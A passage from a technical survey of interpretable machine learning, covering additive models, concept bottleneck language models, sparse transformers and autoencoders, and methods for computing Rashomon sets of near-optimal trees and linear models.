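Their method also adjusts the strength of each network's prior during training and can flatten a curve completely. In intensive-care data, it flattened the curve for bicarbonate because another blood measurement, the anion gap, carried the same information. A reader who saw only the flat curve might wrongly conclude that bicarbonate is unrelated to the risk of death.

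Additive Gaussian processes put the prior directly on the curves. A kernel kⱼ(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the heights of curve j at x and x′, which is high when the two values are close. Adding up the kernels gives the prior for a sum of curves. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, also include interactions, using an identity that for pairs amounts to

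Σ kⱼkₗ over all pairs = ½ [(Σⱼ kⱼ)² − Σⱼ kⱼ²]

The computer can therefore include every pair without going through them one by one. For regression with normal noise and fixed kernel settings, the posterior has an exact formula, so the bands account for correlations between curves.

This accuracy takes a lot of computation. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman, 2022) gives the computation as proportional to N³ for N cases, or NM² if the data are summarised with M representative points. With 100,000 cases and 500 points, the summary reduces the work by a factor of 40,000. Having many inputs can still be a problem. In Bouchiat and colleagues' tests, Lu and colleagues' method ran out of memory on one intensive-care dataset. On another, including all the pairs of inputs reduced its AUC from 0.80 to 0.72. *Fast Evaluation of Additive Kernels* (2024) therefore restricts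 the model to selected small groups of inputs.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-learning system trained on the same problem had found that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could send home the people who most needed treatment. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else they had learned, so the researchers chose logistic regression.

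Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M with 46 inputs on 9,847 patients from the project. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, Caruana writes that the old neural network had probably also learned to lower the risk for chest pain, but no one had noticed because the rule-learning system produced no rule about it.

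The curves also showed that risk did not change between heart rates of 40 and 120, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset used zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or not measured.

An expert can repair an additive model without retraining it, by flattening the asthma term or redrawing it. Flattening treats asthma as harmless, which is also wrong, and the data can't supply the right value because they contain few asthmatic patients who received ordinary care. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease could absorb part of the effect.

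Whether the pattern needs repair depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. A test set can't reveal the problem because its asthma patients received the same special care as those in the training data, so a model that predicts low risk for them scores well.

Accuracy was not the obstacle to using an additive model here. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on 20 tabular datasets.

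### Different curves, same predictions

In the earlier example of two blood pressure devices with almost identical readings, an additive model can give the whole effect to either device or split it between them with almost no change in its predictions. Cyclic boosting tends to split the effect, which makes blood pressure look less important than it is, while a lasso tends to keep one device and drop the other. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining can change the curves of the inputs correlated with it, and that the curves do not show causes.

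Pairwise terms create another ambiguity, even when the inputs are unrelated. Suppose two drugs, A and B, raise a risk score by 1 when a patient takes both and have no effect otherwise. A model can put this effect entirely in the heat map and leave both curves flat, so that neither drug appears to matter on its own. It can also give each drug a curve that isn't flat and adjust the heat map so that the predictions stay the same.

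Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, remove this freedom by defining an interaction as only what the single-input curves can't explain. Their algorithm takes the average of each row of the heat map, subtracts it from the row and adds it to the corresponding curve. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats until every average is zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant. If the four combinations of drugs are equally common, the result is:

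| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drug A: not taken, taken | 0, 0 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| Drug B: not taken, taken | 0, 0 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| Heat map: neither or both | 0 or 1 | +0.25 |
| Heat map: only one | 0 | −0.25 |

Both versions give a total of 1 for a patient who takes both drugs and 0 for everyone else. The second version shows that each drug raises the score by 0.5 on average. This average depends on which patients are in the data. If only 10% of patients took drug B, independently of drug A, the average effect of A would be 0.1, although the model's predictions would be the same.

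The ALS model shows why the standard form is useful. The lasso removed the curve for the time since the disease began but kept ten heat maps that involve it. A reader would have to combine all ten to find the average effect of this input, whereas the algorithm would move that effect back into one curve.

Lu and colleagues build a similar constraint into their Gaussian process from the start. In a test with two inputs, the unconstrained version reached three different solutions in nine runs. In the solution they plotted, the pairwise term included part of the individual effects. The constrained version reached the same solution every time. On a dataset with eight inputs, two curves and one heat map explained over 99% of the variation in the predictions, whereas the earlier method had needed an eight-way interaction.

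A standard form makes the curves unique for a given set of predictions, but it doesn't determine which model to use when models differ only where there are almost no data, such as for patients whose two blood pressure readings are far apart.

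## Neural networks trained to be readable

An additive model can give each input its own curve because each column of a table means the same thing in every row. Photographs, recordings and text have no such columns, so a model has to compute useful features from them before it can make predictions. Neural networks do this well, but their features are usually unreadable. Several research groups have changed the training so that people can read at least some of the features.

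### Why pixels and letters need learned features

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Turning the camera slightly changes nearly all of them, even though the picture still shows the same bird. A short decision tree over these inputs might test whether one pixel is brighter than 0.6 and then whether another is darker than 0.2. Anyone could follow these tests, but they have nothing to do with birds, and a few of them can't detect a bird that may be anywhere in the picture. The fortieth letter of a review or the air pressure at one instant of a recording is as uninformative as a single pixel.

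Counting words gives inputs that do have meanings, as in the text classifier with 47,152 words described earlier. But the counts lose the word order, so "good but not cheap" and "cheap but not good" have identical counts.

A neural network computes its features in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called activations, which the network calculates from the layer before. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so a single activation need not match a single concept. Under a common hypothesis called superposition, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts, so a person studying neurons one at a time would find no clear pattern.

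### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a list of named concepts, and a simple final layer makes the decision from those alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the two parts of the training loss:

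loss = prediction loss(y, ψ(φ(x))) + λ × concept loss(c, φ(x))

The network φ turns the input x into concept scores, and the final layer ψ turns the scores into a prediction. The concept loss compares the scores with human labels c, and the prediction loss compares the prediction with the true outcome y. If ψ is linear, an L1 penalty on its weights makes it a sparse linear model like those in the earlier sections.

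If the final layer computes the log-odds of arthritis as 2 × bone spurs + 1.5 × narrowed joint − 2, a bone spur score of 0.2 and a narrowed joint score of 0.9 give a risk of 44%. When a radiologist who can see bone spurs in the picture changes the first score to 1, the risk rises to 79%. The radiologist couldn't make this correction in an ordinary network because it has no separate score for bone spurs.

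The design needs concept labels for the training data, and it can lose accuracy. If two species of bird differ only in tail length and tail length isn't on the list of concepts, a strict bottleneck can't separate them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loss of information as a frequent weakness. One fix is to add a side channel of unnamed scores that bypasses the concepts, and to use extra training to remove concept information from it. This recovers accuracy, but people can't interpret the side channel's scores.

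### Leakage

Concept scores can also contain information that their names don't mention. Suppose a model has one concept, yellow wings, and has to separate two equally common species that both have them. If every photo gets a score of 0.98, the final layer can only guess. But if the network gives species A a score of 0.98 and species B a score of 0.90, a final layer that computes 100 × score − 94 gets log-odds of +4 for A and −4 for B. With λ = 1:

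| | Concept loss | Prediction loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 for both species | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.98 for A, 0.90 for B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Training both parts together therefore favours the second solution. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept predictions look perfect, but their exact values differ between the species. Corrections then stop working, because setting a species B bird's score to 1, the right answer for yellow wings, changes the log-odds to +6 and the model predicts species A.

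*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard loss allows this because a score that predicts a concept can also contain other information. The paper adds a penalty on any such information in each score. A simpler remedy, from Koh and colleagues, is to train the final layer on the true labels instead of the predicted scores. The final layer then never learns to use the decimals, but it has to work with imperfect scores once people use the model.

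Two recent designs change the bottleneck. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a frozen image-and-language model to write several captions for each picture, and trains a text classifier on the captions alone. Because the caption writer is frozen, training the classifier can't push extra information into the captions. *Chat-CBM* (2025) keeps the concept scores but has a frozen language model choose the label, so users can add or remove concepts in words. The language model is a black box that replaces the linear layer, so people can read the concepts but can no longer add up their contributions.

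### A language model with a concept layer

*From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that concepts have only recently become part of the core design of language models. One set of models from 2025 used narrow lists of concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. A general language model needs a far longer list, as well as concept labels for all its training text.

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs automated the labelling. A language model attached about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages, and further processing merged the tags into just over 33,000 concepts. A smaller network then used these concepts to label about 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

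The resulting model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Just before the output layer, it splits its activations into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. The score of each possible next token y is then

Σᵢ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, Kᵢ is the concept's learned direction, and W_y holds the output weights for token y. The second sum covers about 100,000 unnamed concepts in the same way, and ε is the residual. The formula is exact, so a user can see how much each concept added to a token's score. After a second stage of training, each score depends on at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, plus the residual.

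The labels show which concepts occur in a passage but not where. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…, where each k is the concept's score on one token. If three tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the passage's score is about 0.93. Two more losses shrink the residual and discourage the unnamed concepts from repeating the named ones.

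To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels in the first stage of training. It phased this out in the second stage, so only the concept loss still ties the scores to their labels. Guide Labs reports four interpretability measures, but none of them tests for leakage directly.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with an average of 57.8%. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on a partly different set of tests, while five such models averaged 45.4%. The models also differ in data and computation, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of the concept layer.

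Guide Labs also trained much smaller models on the same data, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. As computation increased, the error fell slightly faster in the models with the concept layer, partly because the concept library takes up most of the parameters in the smallest of them. This is good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with size over that range, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is at eight billion parameters, where Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B only with other developers' models.

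In the final model, concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. But this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. If named concepts contribute 0.1, unnamed ones 0.8 and the residual 0.1, the figure is 90%, though a reader would recognise only the 10% from named concepts. Dropping the residual would raise the figure to 100%, but Guide Labs kept it because removing it hurt performance too much. The measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled during instruction tuning.

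The rest of the network, which decides how active each concept is, remains a black box. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. With Steerling-8B, a reader can see that a concept raised the probability of a word, but not why the network activated that concept.

Building concepts into the model didn't automatically give good control either. When Guide Labs steered the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was added. Extra training on steering improved both concept expression and fluency. After this training, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than a plain prompt instruction had before it, but the text was much less fluent, so the scores combining expression and fluency were about equal.

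### Transformers with most weights at zero

A concept layer makes only the end of the network readable. Sparse weights could in principle make the whole calculation readable. If each neuron can connect to only a few others, the network has less scope to spread one concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code in this way. A transformer is the standard network for language, and it alternates between attention layers, which copy information from earlier tokens, and layers of ordinary neurons. Each training step works as follows:

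1. Update every weight by gradient descent, including the weights that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

The share of weights kept falls gradually from 100% to its target, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. The second step enforces the same kind of limit as best subset selection, but it gives no proof that the remaining connections are the best ones.

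To test the result, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that still does the task well when every other neuron is fixed at its average value. They learned an on-off switch for each neuron by gradient descent, using a smooth approximation of the switch's slope, much as gradient-trained trees do for their splits. At the same overall prediction loss, the circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

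One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The entire circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

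Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, and the model uses two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same two brackets are among 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and found it in the full model on long lists. It also occurred in dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the circuit, because the prediction could have been wrong.

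Each of the three circuits studied closely took a researcher about a day to work out, and the tasks were chosen because they looked simple. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also do other jobs, and some neurons carry information in how strongly they fire, which is harder to describe than whether they fire.

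Sparsity reduces accuracy if the total number of weights stays the same. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights is more accurate and easier to read, because it has more ways to arrange its connections. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones. They hope to make sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020.

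They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with small translators between the two models' activations at every layer. Changing the quotation-mark signal in one sparse model changed the dense model's choice of closing mark. This could help with studying models that would take too much compute to train sparsely. However, the sparse model is a post hoc explanation of the dense one, and the tests cover only two simple behaviours.

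A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights instead of circuits. It found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights, far more than in dense models. The paper's total also counts zero weights as interpretable, which inflates it, so the result for non-zero weights is more informative. Even if every weight had a clear meaning, a reader would still have to combine millions of them to understand the whole model.

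### Sparse dictionaries

A third approach looks for readable combinations of neurons. Let x be the activations in one layer for one input. A dictionary D has many columns, each a direction that may stand for a concept, and the list f gives the strength of each. We want to rebuild x from a few columns:

minimise ‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The second term is an L1 penalty, so with D fixed this is the lasso again, with dictionary columns in place of inputs.

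A layer with two neurons shows how this method handles superposition. Suppose the dictionary has three columns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activations are (1, 1). Strengths of 1 on the first two columns rebuild the activations exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A strength of 1.41 on the third column also rebuilds them, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The objective is therefore lower for the explanation with one concept, and a layer can have more concepts than neurons. As in the lasso, the penalty also shrinks the strengths. With λ = 0.2, the best strength on the third column is 1.31 instead of 1.41.

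The objective has a Bayesian reading. Assume that x is Df plus normal noise with variance s², and give each strength a Laplace prior, the double-exponential distribution behind the lasso, with scale b:

P(x | f) ∝ exp(−‖x − Df‖² / 2s²)

P(f) ∝ exp(−‖f‖₁ / b)

−log P(f | x) = ‖x − Df‖² / 2s² + ‖f‖₁ / b + constant

Multiplying the last line by 2s² gives the objective, with λ = 2s²/b. The best f is therefore the MAP estimate, which does not include a measure of uncertainty.

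Learning the dictionary means choosing D and every f to minimise the total over many inputs. The columns of D need a fixed length, because otherwise doubling D and halving f would cut the penalty without changing the fit. Solving a separate lasso for each of billions of activations would be far too slow.

A sparse autoencoder replaces these separate problems with a single quick calculation, f = max(0, Mx + b), where M is a matrix and b is now a list of constants. Stochastic gradient descent trains M, b and D together on the same objective, so the autoencoder learns to produce approximate MAP estimates. Since the strengths in f can't be negative, the matching prior is the positive half of the Laplace distribution.

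Sparse autoencoders can be scaled to very large networks. In 2024, Anthropic trained one with about 34 million features on activations from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation, so GPT-4 clearly uses information that the features don't capture.

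### Why a fitted dictionary is still an explanation

When researchers fit a dictionary to a finished network, the network keeps using the original activations x, not the reconstruction Df. The dictionary is therefore a post hoc explanation, however large and detailed it is. People also have to name the features afterwards, usually by looking at examples that activate them strongly.

The features may not be unique either. Madsen and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which different random starting points produced different features, and random autoencoders matched trained ones on some standard tests. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, describes similar disappointments, such as a feature researchers had labelled "God" that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

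A more basic objection is that a direction may not have one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer the model towards one task but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated one. In a dictionary, a stronger direction means more of the same concept and a sum of directions means a combination of their concepts, so neither result fits. Hewitt constructed these directions deliberately, so most dictionary features may not behave this way, but the results show that a feature's label needs testing at several strengths.

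The same objection applies to steering in Steerling-8B. Steering adds a direction several layers before the output, and the remaining layers can process it in complicated ways. The objection doesn't affect the formula for token scores, because the output layer is linear by design.

Language models can also describe a trained network's activations in words, without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild it from the description. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

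### XNNTab: predicting through the dictionary

A dictionary can be part of the model if the prediction uses nothing else. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, do this for tabular data in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary neural network.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer.
3. Freeze both and retrain the output layer on the rebuilt activations, Df.
4. Multiply the output weights W by the dictionary, giving one set of weights W′ = WD.

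The prediction depends only on W′f, a weighted sum of dictionary features. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can't affect the prediction, so the dictionary no longer leaves out anything the model uses.

Elhadri and colleagues compared XNNTab with other models on seven datasets. The scores below are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes, with 1 as the best possible value:

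| Dataset | Better of logistic regression and tree | XNNTab | XGBoost | Active XNNTab features per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 29 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 33 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3 |
| Forest cover | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
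| Cars | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 27 |

XNNTab matched or slightly beat its original neural network on nearly every dataset, so predicting through the dictionary barely reduced performance. It performed clearly worse than XGBoost only on forest cover, the largest dataset, with 581,012 cases. The comparison leaves out additive models such as EBMs, which would be the most relevant readable competitors.

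To name each feature, a separate program looks for a short rule that describes the training cases that activate it strongly. On the income data, one rule describes people who are not married, have an education level below 13 and have capital gains of at most 8,028. It covers 76% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, but another feature's rule covers only 24%. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and that some features get no rule at all.

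The weighted sum is therefore exact, but the meaning of each term is approximate, so a person who applied the rules by hand would often get a different answer from the model. Only the spam model is short enough to follow easily. A single forest-cover prediction involves roughly 250 conditions, with 115 active features and about two conditions per rule.

### Networks that write a linear model for each case

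Another design for tables avoids naming learned features by returning to the original columns. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a deep network whose output is a set of coefficients. The model then predicts from

w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + …

Each case gets its own linear model, and an L1 penalty keeps the coefficients small. The terms for each case add up exactly to its score. Kadra and colleagues tested the method on 35 datasets with up to 539,383 cases and 7,201 inputs. They report accuracy comparable to strong black-box models.

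However, a coefficient doesn't show how fast the prediction changes with its input, as it would in an ordinary linear model. Suppose there is one input and the network outputs w(x) = x, so the prediction is x². At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, but a small increase in x raises the prediction by about six times as much, because the coefficient changes too. Almost any function can take this form, so the form alone doesn't make a model simple. In a small test with two inputs, the linear model produced for one point correctly classified 84% of its nearest neighbours, and 77% when the neighbourhood was larger, so the coefficients there were a fair but inexact guide to nearby cases.

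*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, which ties the coefficients to identifiable cases. It uses TabICLv2, a large network that makes predictions for a new table directly from its labelled rows. TICL³ first fits one sparse linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it then finds the rows that TabICLv2 represents most similarly and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs.

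Over 386 evaluations, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. It beat CatBoost, a popular black-box method based on trees, in 266. Users can look up the rows behind TICL³'s local coefficients, which they can't do with Kadra and colleagues' model. But TabICLv2 still selects those rows, and the coefficients don't explain why it treats two patients as similar.

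## Computing the whole set of near-optimal models

Most of the methods described so far return a single model, although many others may fit the data almost as well. For small decision trees and sparse linear models, programs can now find all or nearly all of these near-optimal models. People can then choose among them and check which conclusions hold for every good model.

### Three equally good trees

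For a chosen class of models, such as trees with up to five levels, the Rashomon set is

R = {T : L(T) ≤ L* + ε}

L(T) is the objective of model T, L* is the lowest objective in the class, and ε is a tolerance that the user sets. Many papers give the tolerance as a percentage of L* instead. If L* is 0.20, a tolerance of 10% is the same as ε = 0.02.

The name goes back to a 2001 essay by the statistician Leo Breiman, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. The name refers to the film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) credit Breiman with noticing that most finite datasets have many good models and no single best one.

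Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers, half of whom defaulted. It knows three things about each: whether they had missed a payment before, had a low income, or had just started a new job. Each of these inputs alone predicts default correctly for 90 borrowers and wrongly for 10 (five who defaulted and five who repaid). No two inputs are wrong about the same borrower. With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per leaf, the main candidates are:

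| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split on missed payments | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Split on income | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Split on new job | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| All three inputs, smaller version | 5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| All three inputs, larger version | 0 | 6 | 0.30 |

With ε = 0.02, the Rashomon set consists of the three one-split trees. An exact search for the best tree would return only one of them, with a valid certificate, so the bank would not learn about the other two.

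### TreeFARMS

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list the complete set for sparse trees. It adapts GOSDT, the exact tree search described earlier:

1. GOSDT finds the best tree, which gives L* and therefore the threshold.
2. The program searches again, but now discards a partial tree only if its lower bound is above the threshold. It also switches off two of GOSDT's pruning rules, which never lose the best tree but could lose near-optimal ones.
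3. For each group of cases, it collects the subtrees that could still be part of a tree within the threshold.
4. It pairs left and right subtrees whose combined cost stays within the threshold.

For data on reoffending from the COMPAS investigation, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, the set has about 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS can store large sets by grouping subtrees that cover the same cases and have the same objective value. This works because the objective takes few different values, since every tree makes a whole number of errors and has a whole number of leaves. If 1,000 left subtrees share one value and 1,000 right subtrees share another, one link between the two groups represents a million trees. TreeFARMS can also draw trees at random from this structure without listing them all.

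A count of trees overstates how much choice there is, because different trees can make the same predictions. In the exclusive-or example, a tree that splits on x₁ and then x₂ always makes the same predictions as one that splits on x₂ and then x₁.

### Faster programs for trees

Users rarely know the right tolerance in advance, and one that is slightly too large can produce billions of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) describes SORTD, which lists trees from best to worst so the user can stop at any point. For each split, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees on each side. If the left subtrees have objective values of 0.05 and 0.09 and the right ones 0.06 and 0.08, the totals in order are 0.11, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.17. SORTD computes further subtrees only when it needs them. It also uses a version of MurTree's fast routine for the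 last two levels, and is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

RESPLIT, by Babbar and colleagues, approximates the set of near-optimal trees. It uses SPLIT to find every top part of a tree that would be near-optimal if completed with greedy subtrees, then runs TreeFARMS on the small problems that remain. On six datasets, this made variable importance analysis 8 to 74 times faster, and the results had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the exact ones. But on two of the datasets, only 53% and 60% of RESPLIT's trees belonged to the true set. Most of the others missed the threshold by at most 0.01, which is only partly reassuring because ε was also 0.01.

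Several of the same researchers have since developed a better approximation, PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present. At each possible split, it estimates the cost of completing both sides with a variant of LicketySPLIT. If the total is above the threshold, it drops the split, and otherwise it explores both sides in the same way. It can miss trees whose cost it overestimates, but every tree it returns is within the threshold. On 22 datasets where an exact comparison was possible, it found at least 98% of the set on average. The times below are for five-level trees with λ = 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%:

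| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no inputs | TreeFARMS | SORTD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | 164 | Not finished | 1.8 hours | 17 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Customers leaving | 5,000 | 472 | Not finished | 34 hours | 43 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 96 | Not finished | 18 hours | 2.8 hours | 6 minutes |
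| Particle physics | 11,000,000 | 84 | Not finished | Not finished | Not finished | 40 minutes |

"Not finished" means the program needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. In harder tests, exact programs took over 40 hours or ran out of memory. On two datasets in these tests, none of RESPLIT's trees was in the estimated set, and PRAXIS found over a million trees on each that were better than RESPLIT's best. Nobody knows how many trees PRAXIS missed in these tests.

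### One changed pruning rule for linear models

For sparse linear models, Liu and Lodi compute the Rashomon set by changing when their GPU branch-and-bound solver prunes. Normally, the solver discards a node if its lower bound is no better than the best objective found so far. For the Rashomon set, it discards a node only if the bound is above (1 + ε) times that objective. It stores every model it finds within this threshold. If a new best model lowers the threshold, it removes the stored models that now exceed it.

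The three-input example from the section on linear models shows the difference. The best model used input 1 and had an objective of 26. The node without input 1 had a lower bound of 28, so the solver pruned it. With a tolerance of 15%, the threshold is 29.9, so the solver keeps the node and finds that using only input 2, or only input 3, gives an objective of 29.5. Both models therefore belong to the set.

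Tiny changes to the coefficients of a good model give infinitely many other good models. Liu and Lodi therefore count each subset of inputs once, with its best coefficients. They store the subsets as branching paths, so that {2, 7, 18} and {2, 11, 18} share the part for inputs 18 and 2. If there are too many subsets, the solver can keep only the best N and certify that no others are better.

They tried this on simulated data with 1,000 inputs, ten of which mattered, and kept the best 1,000 models. Input 599 appeared in place of its neighbour, input 600, which was one of the ten that mattered. But the two had similar importance scores across the collection, so a reader could tell that they were almost interchangeable.

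### Does a large set contain a simple model?

If a great many models are near-optimal, it seems likely that at least one of them is simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr turn this intuition into a theorem. They start with a complex class of models and a simple class inside it, such as point scores inside the class of all linear models. The Rashomon ratio, r, is the share of the complex class that is near-optimal. If the simple class were m models drawn at random from the complex one, the chance that it contains a near-optimal model would be about

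1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

With r = 1%, 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance.

The theorem depends on the share of models that are good, so having many good models is not enough. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of five inputs are 1, and all 32 input combinations are equally common. A tree can test the inputs in any order, which can differ between branches, so 1,658,880 different trees make no errors. Each has 32 leaves, because a leaf that skips an input is wrong half the time.

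In practice, near-optimal models are often a tiny share of their model class. Heile and colleagues cite sets that are considered large but make up only about 10⁻³⁷% of their class. At that ratio, the random-draw argument would need about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models.

The assumption that simple models are a random draw is also false, and Semenova and colleagues call it artificial. Their alternative conditions are that similar models have similar losses and that every complex model has a simple one close to it. A count of classification errors does not meet the first condition, because it changes in jumps. The theorem also defines "near-optimal" by the error on new data, which nobody can observe directly. "Simple" here only means belonging to a smaller class, so trees with a thousand leaves can count as simple compared with trees with a million, even though people can't read either.

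The paper's practical advice is more useful than the theorem. If several very different algorithms predict about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. For small trees, the search is now fast enough that it often makes sense to run it without comparing algorithms first.

### Noisy labels

Many outcomes that people want to predict, such as reoffending within two years, depend partly on chance. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this randomness leads to simpler models in four steps:

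1. Noise in the labels makes each model's loss more variable.
2. Training error then becomes a less reliable guide to error on new data.
3. Analysts notice the gap in cross-validation and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is near-optimal.

They tested the third step by adding noise to four datasets, and cross-validation then selected shallower trees. For the fourth, they computed the ratio for trees of one to seven levels on 14 datasets, and it fell as the trees got deeper. They also proved the fourth step for trees, assuming that correct cases clearly outnumber errors in every leaf of every good tree and that some inputs are too weak to produce a good tree on their own.

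Noise can enlarge the set even if the analyst does not change the class. If each label flips with probability ρ, a model's expected error changes from e to

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

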